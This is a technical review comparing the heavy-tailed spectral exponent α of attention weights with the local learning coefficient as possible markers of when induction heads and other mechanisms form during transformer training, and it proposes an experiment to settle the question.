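The random baseline for W_QK should be a product of two random matrices, which has a wider spectrum than the Marchenko–Pastur law gives for one. For the smallest GPT-2, a Hill estimate on the upper half of the nonzero eigenvalues would give an α of about 4 for a random W_QK, compared with 5.2 for a random query matrix. An untrained head would therefore look as if it had learned something if its W_QK were compared with the single-matrix baseline.

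### A signal in the activations

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports a spectral signal that rises before induction heads form, but the signal comes from activations rather than weights. Xu studied Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE, which routes each token through a selection of specialized subnetworks.

1. Run 2,000 sequences that contain a random pair of tokens AB among random filler and end with A.
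2. Record one head's output at the final A in every sequence, giving a matrix with 2,000 rows.
3. Compute the effective rank of this matrix from its squared singular values. (Xu calls the result the participation ratio.)

The effective rank is 1 if a head gives the same output every time, and much higher if its output varies in many directions with the content of the sequence. Xu also measured induction selectivity, which is the head's attention to B divided by the attention B would get if it were spread evenly over the context. Xu counted a head as an induction head once this ratio reached 50. The strongest induction head in the finished Pythia-1B developed as follows.

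| Training tokens | Effective rank of output | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 134 million | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 536 million | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

Xu describes this as a roughly twelvefold lead in tokens, from 0.54 billion to 6.29 billion, but the widely spaced checkpoints exaggerate the lead. In a separate measurement at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, the most selective head already had a ratio of 125, so if it was the same head, the lead was at most fourfold.

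At 536 million tokens, the head also attended to B less than it would have if its attention were spread evenly, so its varied output can't have come from induction. The effective rank then halved before rising again. The early peak may reflect some other way of using the context, which training later replaced or built on.

A high value before formation may reflect the head's value at initialization. For this head, the rise from 2 to 27 is a real change. But *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) reports that heads in the first layer of Pythia models start near an effective rank of 60 and fall to between 2 and 30 by the end of training. Such heads have high values before they have learned anything, so a fair test has to compare each head with its own starting value.

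A test of whether the exponent marks the formation of induction heads must also include heads that never perform induction. Xu's ten sampled induction heads all had a raised effective rank at or before formation, but so did the sampled attention sinks, which are heads that came to attend mainly to the first token. Xu therefore treats a raised effective rank as a general sign of specialization. The earliest public checkpoints for OLMo and OLMoE come after 2 and 20 billion tokens, respectively, so the starting values are unknown.

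The signal can be much more specific in a small model. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model to recall a codeword from earlier in the text. In one run, four first-layer heads stood out, with effective ranks rising from about 2 to 22–25 as the model learned the task. Disabling those four in the trained model cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while disabling four other heads in the same layer had no such effect. But these spectra depend on the heads' inputs and attention patterns, whereas α depends only on the weights.

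Xu's only direct comparison with weight spectra used each head's output matrix, W_O. Across the 640 heads of the three finished models, the stable rank of W_O correlated modestly (0.32) with the effective rank of the activations. No summary of the weight spectrum had a correlation with induction selectivity above 0.29 in absolute value.

This is the closest published result to a head-by-head test of α, and it is discouraging but inconclusive. W_O is subject to the same kind of transformation as W_Q and W_K, and it doesn't determine where the head attends. A correlation across all heads is also a poor way to look for a rare mechanism. If the three induction heads in a model with 128 heads ranked highest on both measures, and the other heads were in random order, the rank correlation would be only about 0.07. Yet the measure would have identified the induction heads perfectly. Checking where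 the known induction heads rank among the other heads in their layer would be more informative.

### Induction heads change jobs

A model can keep its induction ability while the heads that perform induction change. Xu compared the heads that passed the induction test when the first ones appeared with those that passed at the end of training. The overlap, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either, was 0.33 in Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. It was low in OLMo-1B because more heads began performing induction later. In the other two models, some early heads also stopped.

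Some of those early heads had been among the strongest. In OLMoE, the selectivities of the top two fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. In Pythia-1B, disabling the early heads that later dropped out lowered accuracy on the induction task by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed. By the end of training they had become attention sinks, and disabling them had no harmful effect.

A head can lose the induction pattern and still be part of the induction circuit. The OLMoE head that fell from 156 to 1 had started attending to the previous occurrence of the current token, a step that supports induction. Disabling it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, much more than disabling random heads in the same layer did.

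Yin and Steinhardt saw a different transition in Pythia. Many function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which fell as the new function developed. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism, but a head might also perform several functions at once.

Because of these changes, a study that selects induction heads at the final checkpoint and traces their α backwards would miss heads that performed induction only early in training, and would average in heads that began much later. The changes also make it possible to test whether a particular spectral shape marks induction. If it does, the shape should weaken when a head stops performing induction, even though training continues.

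### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive experiment would train small transformers with the same optimizer, data order and learning-rate schedule, and vary only whether induction heads can form. Olsson and colleagues' smeared-key change is useful because it adds only one trainable number per head, which sets a weighted average of each token's key and the previous token's key. It also makes induction heads form earlier in models with two or more layers.

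| Model | Do induction heads form? | Expected result if α marks them |
|---|---|---|
| One layer, ordinary | No | No distinctive shift |
| One layer, smeared keys | Yes | Shift in the induction heads |
| Two layers, ordinary | Yes | Shift in the induction heads |
| Two layers, smeared keys | Yes, earlier | The same shift, earlier |
| Two layers, induction suppressed through the data | Almost none | No distinctive shift |

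If α is only a clock, its curve should follow much the same trend in every row.

Two studies offer ways to produce the case in the last row without changing the architecture. *Patterning* (2026) changed how much selected tokens counted during training. Suppressing the tokens that belong to induction patterns almost entirely prevented induction heads, while giving those tokens more weight made the heads form sooner and score higher. Aoyama and colleagues instead selected training text by how many sequences contained repeated token pairs. With batch size and sequence length unchanged, no induction heads formed when only 30% of sequences had such repeats. Either change also affects what else the model learns, so the one-layer comparison is still necessary.

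Changing the batch size would be a less suitable way to shift when induction heads form, because Martin and Mahoney found that batch size also changes the spectrum directly. By Aoyama and colleagues' formula, cutting the batch size to a quarter delays formation by about 67% in steps. Changing the sequence length is also complicated, because longer sequences made induction heads form earlier in natural text, but in Muşat and colleagues' simplified task, formation time grew with the square of the context length.

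Public checkpoints are too sparse or begin too late for the main test. New runs could save the weights every 10 steps from before the induction score starts to rise until it levels off. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) gives a workable definition of this window for a single head. The window starts when the induction score rises above its early noise level of about 0.1 and covers the sharp climb to a stable level of 0.4 to 0.5.

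The experiment also needs many seeds. In Xu's small codeword model, six seeds used different sets of heads for the same task, sometimes in different layers. Averaging the α of, say, the third head in layer two across seeds would therefore mix induction heads with others. Each head should be identified by its score, and its curve should be aligned on the start of its own formation window. *PolyPythias* (2025), which provides ten seeds at each of five Pythia model sizes, could support a coarser first attempt.

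By a rough calculation, about 16 induction heads would be enough to detect a fall in α from 3 to 2.75 when induction forms, with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that each head has 32 tail eigenvalues and that the change in α otherwise varies between heads by about 0.35. If each run forms three induction heads, the test would need six runs, or more if heads in the same run tend to change together.

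For each induction head, the main result would be the change in the α of its W_QK over the window, minus the median change for other heads in the same layer. Those heads have the same shape, depth and learning rate, so subtracting their median removes much of the change that the layer's heads share. The analysis should include every head that passes the induction test at any checkpoint, use several fixed tail fractions, and report the stable rank alongside α. If the stable rank can be used to tell when induction heads form just as accurately as α, fitting a power law adds nothing. The refined LLC could also be tracked over the same checkpoints.

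A fall or rise in α would count as a marker only if it appeared in the induction heads, came earlier in training when keys were smeared, and disappeared when induction was suppressed. A rise is more likely than a fall if matching uses many nearly equal directions.

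## What does the local learning coefficient measure, and has it picked out mechanisms?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) describes how the loss changes when a model's weights move slightly away from a checkpoint. Estimating it takes data and a lot of computation, whereas α can be computed from the saved weights alone. But researchers have directly compared the LLC with the formation of induction heads, even for individual heads. The most detailed comparison comes from a single small language model, and the estimates depend on settings the researcher must choose.

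### Counting nearby low-loss weights

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the measure through a volume. Take a minimum w* of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As the tolerance ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m = 1, halving a small tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). Specifying a point in the smaller region therefore takes λ more bits.

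In a regular model, each of the d parameters affects the loss independently and the loss is quadratic around its minimum. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid whose width in every direction is proportional to √ε, so its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and the LLC is half the parameter count. Neural networks have a lower LLC because many changes to their weights leave the output almost the same. Four losses, each a function of two weights, show how this works.

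| Loss near its minimum at zero | LLC | Volume left after halving ε |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 50% |
| w₁² (w₂ is unused) | 1/2 | 71% |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 1/2 | 71% |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 84% |

The LLC doesn't measure curvature. The loss 100w₁² + w₂² also has an LLC of 1, because steeper sides change the constant c but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues also prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, which is not true of α.

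Interest in this exponent comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. With n training examples, the free energy of a region around w* is approximately nL + λ log n, where L is the loss at w*. A Bayesian learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose one solution has a loss of 2.00 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 1.99 and an LLC of 30. The learner favours the simpler solution until n reaches about 20,000, then switches abruptly to the more accurate one. This switch is only an analogy for a mechanism forming during training, because ordinary training is not Bayesian inference and taking more steps is not the same as adding examples.

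The LLC is also related to how far a model can be compressed. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, argue that storing a model's weights to within a loss tolerance ε takes about (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. They rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a long range of checkpoints, the coarsest acceptable rounding was linearly related to the estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98. This is a useful but limited check on the estimates at a scale where nobody knows the true values. The LLC rose throughout training, so a shared trend could account for much of the fit, and Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits.

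### Sampling around a checkpoint

Researchers can't measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. They estimate the LLC from how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights wander near the checkpoint:

λ̂ = nβ(E[ℓ_n(w)] − ℓ_n(w*)).

Here ℓ_n is the loss on n examples, β is an inverse temperature that controls how far the weights move, and E is an average over sampled weights. The usual sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), has three steps.

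1. Start at the checkpoint w*.
2. Repeatedly change the weights by (η/2) · [−nβ∇ℓ(w) + γ(w* − w)] plus Gaussian noise of variance η. The gradient of a small batch pulls the weights towards low loss, the γ term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise makes them explore.
3. Average the loss over the steps of several such chains, subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ.

A single weight with loss aw² shows why the formula works. If the sampler visits w with probability proportional to e^(−nβaw²), the average of aw² is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, whatever the value of a. For a quartic loss, the same calculation gives 1/4. Adding the contributions of separate weights reproduces the LLCs in the first three rows of the table.

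With the pull towards the checkpoint, the quadratic weight contributes ½ · 1/(1 + γ/(2nβa)), which is less than 1/2 and depends on curvature through a. A change in curvature can therefore change the estimate even when the true LLC stays the same.

The size of this effect depends on the settings, which vary widely. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied a language model. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used transformers that learn regression problems from examples in the prompt, and *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) used a network that groks modular addition.

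| Setting | Hoogland and colleagues | *Dynamics of Transient Structure* | *Superposition as Lossy Compression* |
|---|---|---|---|
| nβ | about 22 | 30 | 2 |
| Pull towards the checkpoint, γ | 100 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Step size, η | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.003 |
| Sampling | 20 chains of 200 steps | 8 chains of 1,500 steps, after discarding 2,500 | 500 samples over 2 chains |

At the language model's settings, a weight contributes only half of what it should to the estimate if moving it by 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.02. Moving the same distance in most single directions in a large model probably raises the loss by less than that, so the estimate is likely to be well below the true LLC. Values from different papers are not comparable, and even within one paper the shape of the curve is more reliable than its absolute values.

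Researchers usually choose the settings by trying a grid of values and looking for a range where the estimate hardly depends on the step size. The estimate explodes if the step is too large, and the chains don't explore enough to converge if it is too small. If γ is too weak, a chain can escape to a solution with lower loss than the checkpoint, which can even make the estimate negative. Settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier, so Hoogland and colleagues recommend checking several checkpoints. They also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother. For their model of only about 3 million parameters, computing one full curve took around 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor.

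The theory also assumes that w* is a minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't. Hoogland and colleagues still got stable estimates throughout training when the pull was strong enough, but they describe why this works as an open problem.

LLC estimates can be checked on deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices without any nonlinear step, because their exact LLCs are known. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared five samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Plain SGLD could get the average right, but only at step sizes where many of its runs diverged. It also underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions. A version that rescales each weight's step by its recent gradients was accurate over a wider range of step sizes and ranked the LLCs correctly more often.

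The same researchers then estimated LLCs for single attention heads in a four-layer transformer. Only the rescaled sampler gave consistent curves. When the step size was too large, it failed visibly, while plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates with no sign of error. The main results on induction heads, from 2024, came from plain SGLD.

### Stages in a two-layer language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They smoothed its LLC curve and divided training into five stages, with boundaries where the slope with respect to the logarithm of the training step came close to zero. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention patterns in each stage.

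| Stage | Steps | What changed, measured without the LLC |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approached the best possible using only the current token |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model began to use token positions and learned common sequences of three and four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads attended more to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads became induction heads, and later tokens in a text became easier to predict than earlier ones |
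| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | No significant change found |

The steps are specific to this model. In Pythia-1B, Xu found that most of the induction circuit formed within about 5,000 steps.

The match between stages and mechanisms is suggestive but loose. The previous-token scores of the two first-layer heads rose across both LM3 and LM4, and the heads that later formed the circuit had already begun to read from one another during LM2, so the circuit began to form before the boundary at step 6,500. Choosing the boundaries first and then searching for changes also makes a match easier to find, since a language model early in training is always learning something. Where the boundaries fall depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and the threshold for a flat slope. Once these are fixed, however, an algorithm can find the boundaries without further judgment.

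Two results make coincidence less likely. All five training runs with different random seeds showed stages LM1 to LM4, although LM5 split further in three of them. The stage boundaries also aren't clearly visible in the language model's loss curve, so the LLC seems to provide information that the loss doesn't, which is one part of the added-information test.

The LLC fell during LM3, while the first half of the induction circuit was developing. If a new mechanism simply added complexity, the LLC would have risen. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interactions between heads may explain the fall, but they leave the cause open. In singular learning theory, the examples of switching between solutions involve a rising LLC. A falling LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but no one has fully explained when training should produce one.

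Other small models show that a fall in the LLC can have several causes. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on regression problems. Its LLC fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000, while many weights in its final normalization layer went to zero. The output then depended on fewer parameters, which probably explains part of the fall without any new mechanism. Curvature measures based on the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) detected only one of this model's four stage boundaries.

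In Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, the LLC fell as a one-layer model changed how it sorted lists of ten numbers. The model's two attention heads at first copied overlapping ranges of numbers, but later each head took over separate ranges. The heads divided the numbers this way even without weight decay. But the total rank of the heads' attention and copying matrices began to drop at the same time, so this measure, which takes much less compute, would have shown when the change happened just as well.

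LLC estimates also vary between runs. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) trained an agent to find the shortest path across a grid and estimated the LLC during the agent's first performance plateau. The average over 25 seeds was 28.4, with a spread of 5.7. A change of a few units in a single run of that task would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

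### One attention head at a time

A curve for the whole model can't show which component changed. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore restrict the measurement in two ways. To refine it by weights, they freeze everything except one head and let the sampler move only that head's weights. To refine it by data, they compute the loss on a different kind of text, such as computer code. If v stands for the head's weights, u* for the frozen ones and ℓ′ for the loss on the chosen text, the estimator becomes

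λ̂ = nβ(E[ℓ′(u*, v)] − ℓ′(u*, v*)).

They applied this to the same kind of two-layer model, which has eight heads in each layer. Separate behavioural tests had identified two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, and two induction heads. The other eleven mostly predicted multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens that may have gaps, such as a pair of brackets. When an algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their LLC curves, the groups matched these types.

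Induction heads ended training with a low LLC, and heads that had memorized many multigrams ended with a higher one, so a high LLC is not a sign of an induction head. The difference makes sense if the refined LLC measures how much information a head stores, because a rule for copying an earlier pattern takes less information than a list of phrases.

The LLC separates the induction heads more clearly when measured on code, because code repeats variable names and syntax. On code, it was higher for the induction heads than for the second-layer multigram heads. The two induction heads, which Wang and colleagues label 1:6 and 1:7 (counting layers and heads from zero), had almost identical final LLCs on ordinary text, but 1:6 had the higher one on code. Removing 1:6 most harmed predictions of repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which supports the idea that 1:6 had specialized.

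The two heads also developed at different times. On code, the LLC of 1:7 reached its steepest point and its peak several thousand steps before that of 1:6. Wang and colleagues checked this with ablation, replacing one head's output with its average value and measuring in-context learning as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. With 1:7 removed, the model has to rely on 1:6, so the step at which this score drops shows when 1:6 becomes useful. That drop coincided with the peak in the LLC of 1:6, and removing 1:6 instead gave the matching result for 1:7. The LLC of both heads measured together peaked at the end of the drop in the intact model's score.

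This is good evidence on timing and location, since the curves distinguish two heads of the same type in the same layer. However, the peak marks the end of a head's formation, so it would not give an early warning. The LLC and ablation are also only partly independent checks. Both disturb a head and measure how much the loss increases, so both should respond when the head becomes important for in-context learning. Their agreement shows that the sampler is measuring something real, but not that the LLC detects more than importance.

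The refined LLC also led Wang and colleagues to a mechanism they had not already identified. They measured each head's LLC on text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. From LM3 onwards, the LLC of the first-layer multigram heads fell unusually far. This suggested that the heads were losing simple multigrams and taking on another function, perhaps supplying information to the second layer.

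The researchers tested this idea using head 1:5, which matches brackets. They replaced the first-layer multigram heads' outputs with averages, but only in the input to 1:5. On nested brackets, this made predictions worse from about the time the first-layer heads were thought to have changed function. On brackets without nesting, the effect was small by the end of training. The refined LLC provided clues about where and when to look, and interventions on the model identified the mechanism. This is a more realistic use of the LLC than expecting to identify a mechanism from a peak alone.

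All these detailed results come from small attention-only models, though Wang and colleagues included some analysis of other seeds. The true LLC of a transformer remains unknown, and they trust the order of the heads' estimates more than the exact values.

### Does the LLC follow grokking or the weight norm?

In grokking, the LLC of the whole network can follow test loss even though it is estimated from training data alone. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 53 with 100 random seeds. After the networks had fitted their training data, the average LLC rose to a peak, then fell as validation accuracy climbed, closely resembling the validation loss curve.

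They interpret this as a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler one that generalizes. Training accuracy had levelled off long before, so it can't explain the fall. But a standard estimate of total curvature behaved like the LLC until grokking was over, after which the curvature rose while the LLC continued to fall. The LLC therefore gave little information beyond curvature while the network was learning to generalize.

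The weight norm is an even simpler alternative. *Omnigrok* (2022) tracked it in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 113. The norm rose while the model overfitted and dropped below its starting value when the model generalized. Starting with smaller weights and holding the norm constant almost eliminated the delay between the rise in training accuracy and the rise in test accuracy. Forum readers who reran a similar small grokking experiment found that the weight norm followed much the same curve as the LLC and the test loss.

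The LLC and the weight norm don't always move together. Late in the training of Hoogland and colleagues' regression transformer, the LLC fell while the weight norm rose. Grokking doesn't require a falling norm. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks trained with Adam and no weight decay grokked modular addition and subtraction while their norm kept increasing. It would be useful to estimate the LLC in those runs, because if it still fell at the transition, a falling norm couldn't be the reason.

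Another option is to control the norm directly. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) rescales the weights after every step to keep their norm at a chosen multiple of its value at grokking. The controlled and ordinary runs share their initial weights and data. Measuring the LLC in both would show how much of the LLC's fall remains when the norm can't change. A difference in curvature could still affect the estimate, because of the pull towards the checkpoint.

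### Exact values for quadratic networks

The networks that Cullen and colleagues studied are simple enough to allow closed-form values. Each hidden unit squares its input, so with K hidden units the k-th output is

f_k(x) = Σ_j v_kj (w_j · x)².

For addition modulo p, the input has 2p entries and there are p outputs. Each hidden unit therefore has 3p weights. Multiplying its input weights by a constant and dividing its output weights by the square of that constant changes nothing, so only 3p − 1 directions affect the function. If there is no further redundancy and the network isn't too wide, the LLC is

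λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

For p = 53 and K = 1,024, this gives 80,896, slightly less than half the parameter count (81,408), so the formula describes a network with very little degeneracy. In experiments, the final LLC rose linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts. But the parameter count, 3pK, also rises linearly with both, so the same result would appear if the LLC were a fixed share of that count. Because the LLC grows with p and K, two networks that have both learned modular addition can have very different LLCs.

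Cullen and colleagues model memorization as training only the output weights while the hidden features stay fixed, and derive an LLC between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2 for it. In the same example, this range is about 2,800 to 27,100, far below the 80,896 for the generalizing solution. Taken literally, the formulas contradict the account of grokking, which requires the generalizing solution to have the lower LLC.

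The comparison is unfair because the memorization formula leaves out the hidden weights, which the sampler can move. The generalizing value is also only a reference point. Cullen and colleagues note that a trained network may use fewer distinct hidden units than it has, which would lower its LLC. In this example, the LLC would fall below the top of the memorization range only if the network used about a third of its hidden units or fewer. The closed-form values therefore don't yet explain the fall in the LLC observed experimentally during grokking.

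### Movement without a transition

A forum post from May 2026 comes closest to running the prevention test for the LLC, though in a network much smaller than any language model. The network compresses a few features, most of which are absent from any given input, into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. In a clear example run, the effective rank of its weight matrix stays near 1.81 and then jumps to 2.00.

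Only about 25% of the 20 seeds showed that clean jump. In those runs, the LLC was consistently higher at the steepest point than at randomly chosen points. The features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, so the higher LLC reflected the later change in rank. With only one seed, researchers might have seen a convincing match or none.

The post then varied the sparsity, which is how often features are absent. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network represents just two features and goes through no transition, yet the LLC drifted about three times as far during training as at the standard sparsity of 0.7. A large change in the LLC is therefore not evidence that a mechanism has formed.

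The experiment is weaker evidence about the turning points that Hoogland and colleagues used to define stages, because total drift and the shape of a curve are different signals. Changing the sparsity also changes the data and the scale of the loss, which can alter the size of the drift for reasons unrelated to any mechanism. The post tested the LLC of the whole network, but the refined LLC could be tested in the experiment proposed above for α. If its peaks on code still appeared when the training data suppressed induction heads, they couldn't be a marker of induction.

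## What can each measure see that the other cannot?

α and the LLC describe different things. α summarizes how unequal the largest eigenvalues of one matrix are. The LLC describes how much room the weights have to move around a solution before the loss rises. In a simple linear network, where the exact coefficient is available, either one can change while the other stays the same.

| | α | LLC |
|---|---|---|
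| Input | Saved weights | Saved weights, data and a loss function |
| Applies to | One matrix whose spectrum has a tail | A minimum of the loss, for all the weights or one component's |
| Unchanged by | Rotating a matrix's inputs or outputs, or rescaling the whole matrix | Any smooth, invertible change of coordinates |
| Cost per checkpoint | One decomposition of each matrix | Hundreds to thousands of gradient steps |
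| Main sources of error | Cutoff, short tails, matrix shape | Step size, too few steps, pull towards the checkpoint |
| Exact values to check against | None for trained layers | Linear networks and a few other simple models |

Estimating the LLC takes much more compute than calculating α. According to Lau and colleagues, each sample takes roughly as much compute as one training step. With the 20 chains of 200 steps that Hoogland and colleagues used, one checkpoint takes about as much as 4,000 training steps. Researchers can also calculate α when a developer keeps the training data secret, which is one reason Wilson and colleagues prefer measures based on weights alone. But α has only one value per matrix, whereas researchers can measure the LLC separately on code and on ordinary text.

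Sampling errors in LLC estimates tend to have a known direction. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, warn that too few steps or too small a step size gives an underestimate, while too large a step size can give an overestimate. Even a slow upward drift in the sampled loss can mean the estimate is far too low.

Researchers can test LLC estimates against exact values only in a few simple models. One reason, according to *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025), is that mathematicians have mostly studied the underlying quantity over the complex numbers, where it is always below one. No such check exists for α. Prakash and Martin acknowledge that some very well-trained models have layers with α far above 2, and that nobody fully understands why.

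### Which changes leave each measure alone?

α can change even when a network's function doesn't. Take a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's function and its exact LLC unchanged. But if a layer has two units with perpendicular incoming weights of length 1, this changes its eigenvalues from 1 and 1 to 100 and 1. As with the query and key matrices of an attention head, α then depends on how the network happens to divide the work between neighbouring matrices.

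Furman and Lau tested whether LLC estimates share this invariance. They rescaled two adjacent layers of small ReLU networks by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, and the estimates stayed constant within sampling error. However, they had to adjust the sampler's step size for each layer by hand to compensate. Nobody knows the right adjustment in advance for an ordinary trained network, so a poorly tuned estimate can change even when the exact LLC doesn't.

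Neither measure shows how simple a function is in itself. Furman and Lau give an example with a single weight w that blends two functions:

f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x).

Let f₁ be the identity and f₂ a random lookup table. Near w = 1 the squared error grows as (w − 1)², so the identity, the simpler function, has an LLC of 1/2. Near w = 0 the error grows as w¹⁶, so the lookup table has an LLC of 1/16. The LLC describes how easily a particular model can represent a function, and this model represents the lookup table more easily.

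### A linear network with a known answer

Suppose a network computes BAx, where A and B are 10-by-10 matrices, and the data come from a true map T plus noise. The rank r of T is the number of independent directions in its output. Any pair of matrices with BA = T fits equally well.

Aoyagi and Watanabe solved this case in 2005 for every combination of layer sizes and rank, as *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) notes. Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, reproduce the formula. With M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, and no layer too wide relative to the other two, the global learning coefficient is

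MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8,

plus 1/8 if M + N + H + r is odd. When all three widths are 10 and r is even, this simplifies to (10 + r)(30 − r)/8.

| Rank of the true map | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global learning coefficient | 37.5 | 40 | 45.5 | 47 | 50 | 50 |

A separate argument confirms the values at ranks 0 and 10. *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, 2024) proves that the coefficient of a linear network is half the difference between the number of parameters, here 200, and the dimension of the set of solutions. At rank 10, replacing A with SA and B with BS⁻¹ gives another solution for any invertible S, so the solutions form a 100-dimensional set and the coefficient is (200 − 100)/2 = 50. At rank 0, the product BA must be zero. The largest family of solutions has an A of rank 5, with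 75 free parameters, and a B that sends every output of A to zero, with 50 free parameters. The set of solutions therefore has dimension 125, and the coefficient is (200 − 125)/2 = 37.5.

The formula doesn't depend on the sizes of T's nonzero singular values, because a change of basis turns T into any other map of the same rank and stretches the loss only by a bounded factor, which can't alter the exponent. *Bayesian Generalization Error in Linear Neural Networks with Concept Bottleneck Structure* (Hayashi and Sawada, 2023) uses the same reasoning to show that correlations between the inputs don't change the coefficient either, as long as the inputs vary in every direction. Correlated data may, however, be one cause of heavy-tailed weight spectra.

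In a wider network, with 1,000 units in each layer and a true map T of rank 100, weight decay favours a balanced solution, in which A and B both have rank 100 and share each singular value of T equally. The nonzero eigenvalues of AᵀA are then the singular values of T. These eigenvalues could follow a power law with α = 2 or α = 4, and the coefficient would be 398,750 in both cases.

The LLC at a particular solution can be higher than the global coefficient, which is the smallest LLC among all the best solutions. In the width-10 network, the LLC is 50 whenever either matrix is invertible, regardless of the rank of T. Without weight decay, training would usually leave both matrices invertible, with some singular values that are tiny but not zero. An estimate can still be below 50, because these values are too small for the sampler to separate from zero. At balanced solutions, the LLC equals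 the global value.

In practice, estimates follow rank well but not perfectly. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of r units. The expected coefficient is r(200 − r)/2. The estimates followed a curve of the right shape but were about 12% too low at r = 50.

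The estimated LLC can also depend on how fast the singular values decay, even though the exact LLC doesn't. The loss is less steep along weakly learned directions, so the sampler's pull towards the checkpoint reduces their contribution most. Suppose that 100 learned directions have a largest eigenvalue of 10, and that a direction with an eigenvalue of 1 contributes half of what it should. By a rough calculation, the directions would keep 75% of their total contribution at α = 4 but only 24% at α = 2. An experiment could therefore find that α and the estimated LLC fall together only because the sampler undercounts weak directions.

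### When the network learns a new direction

A linear network that starts from very small weights learns one direction at a time. Its loss stays almost level near a saddle point, then drops as the next direction grows. Furman and Lau tracked such a run with a modified LLC estimator, and the estimate rose each time the loss dropped. They point out that the LLC wasn't needed here, because the loss and the sum of the singular values already showed the steps.

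In the network with 1,000 units per layer, going from 100 directions to 101 raises the global coefficient by 225, or 0.06%, which could easily go undetected in an estimate for the whole network. The same change might raise or lower α. If the tail has 100 eigenvalues and α = 3, adding one at ten times the cutoff lowers α to 2.93, while adding one at 1.2 times the cutoff raises it to 3.01.

α can even stay almost constant while the network learns most of its task. Suppose the true map has 100 directions whose strengths follow a power law with α = 3, and the network learns the strongest first. At each stage, the fit starts at the weakest direction learned so far.

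| Directions learned | Fitted α | Coefficient for a map of that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.2 | 381,172 |
| 50 | 3.1 | 387,188 |
| 100 | 3.1 | 398,750 |

The top part of a power law is itself a power law with the same exponent, so α hardly changes as the network learns 75 more directions after the first 25. The small decline in α comes from fitting a short tail.

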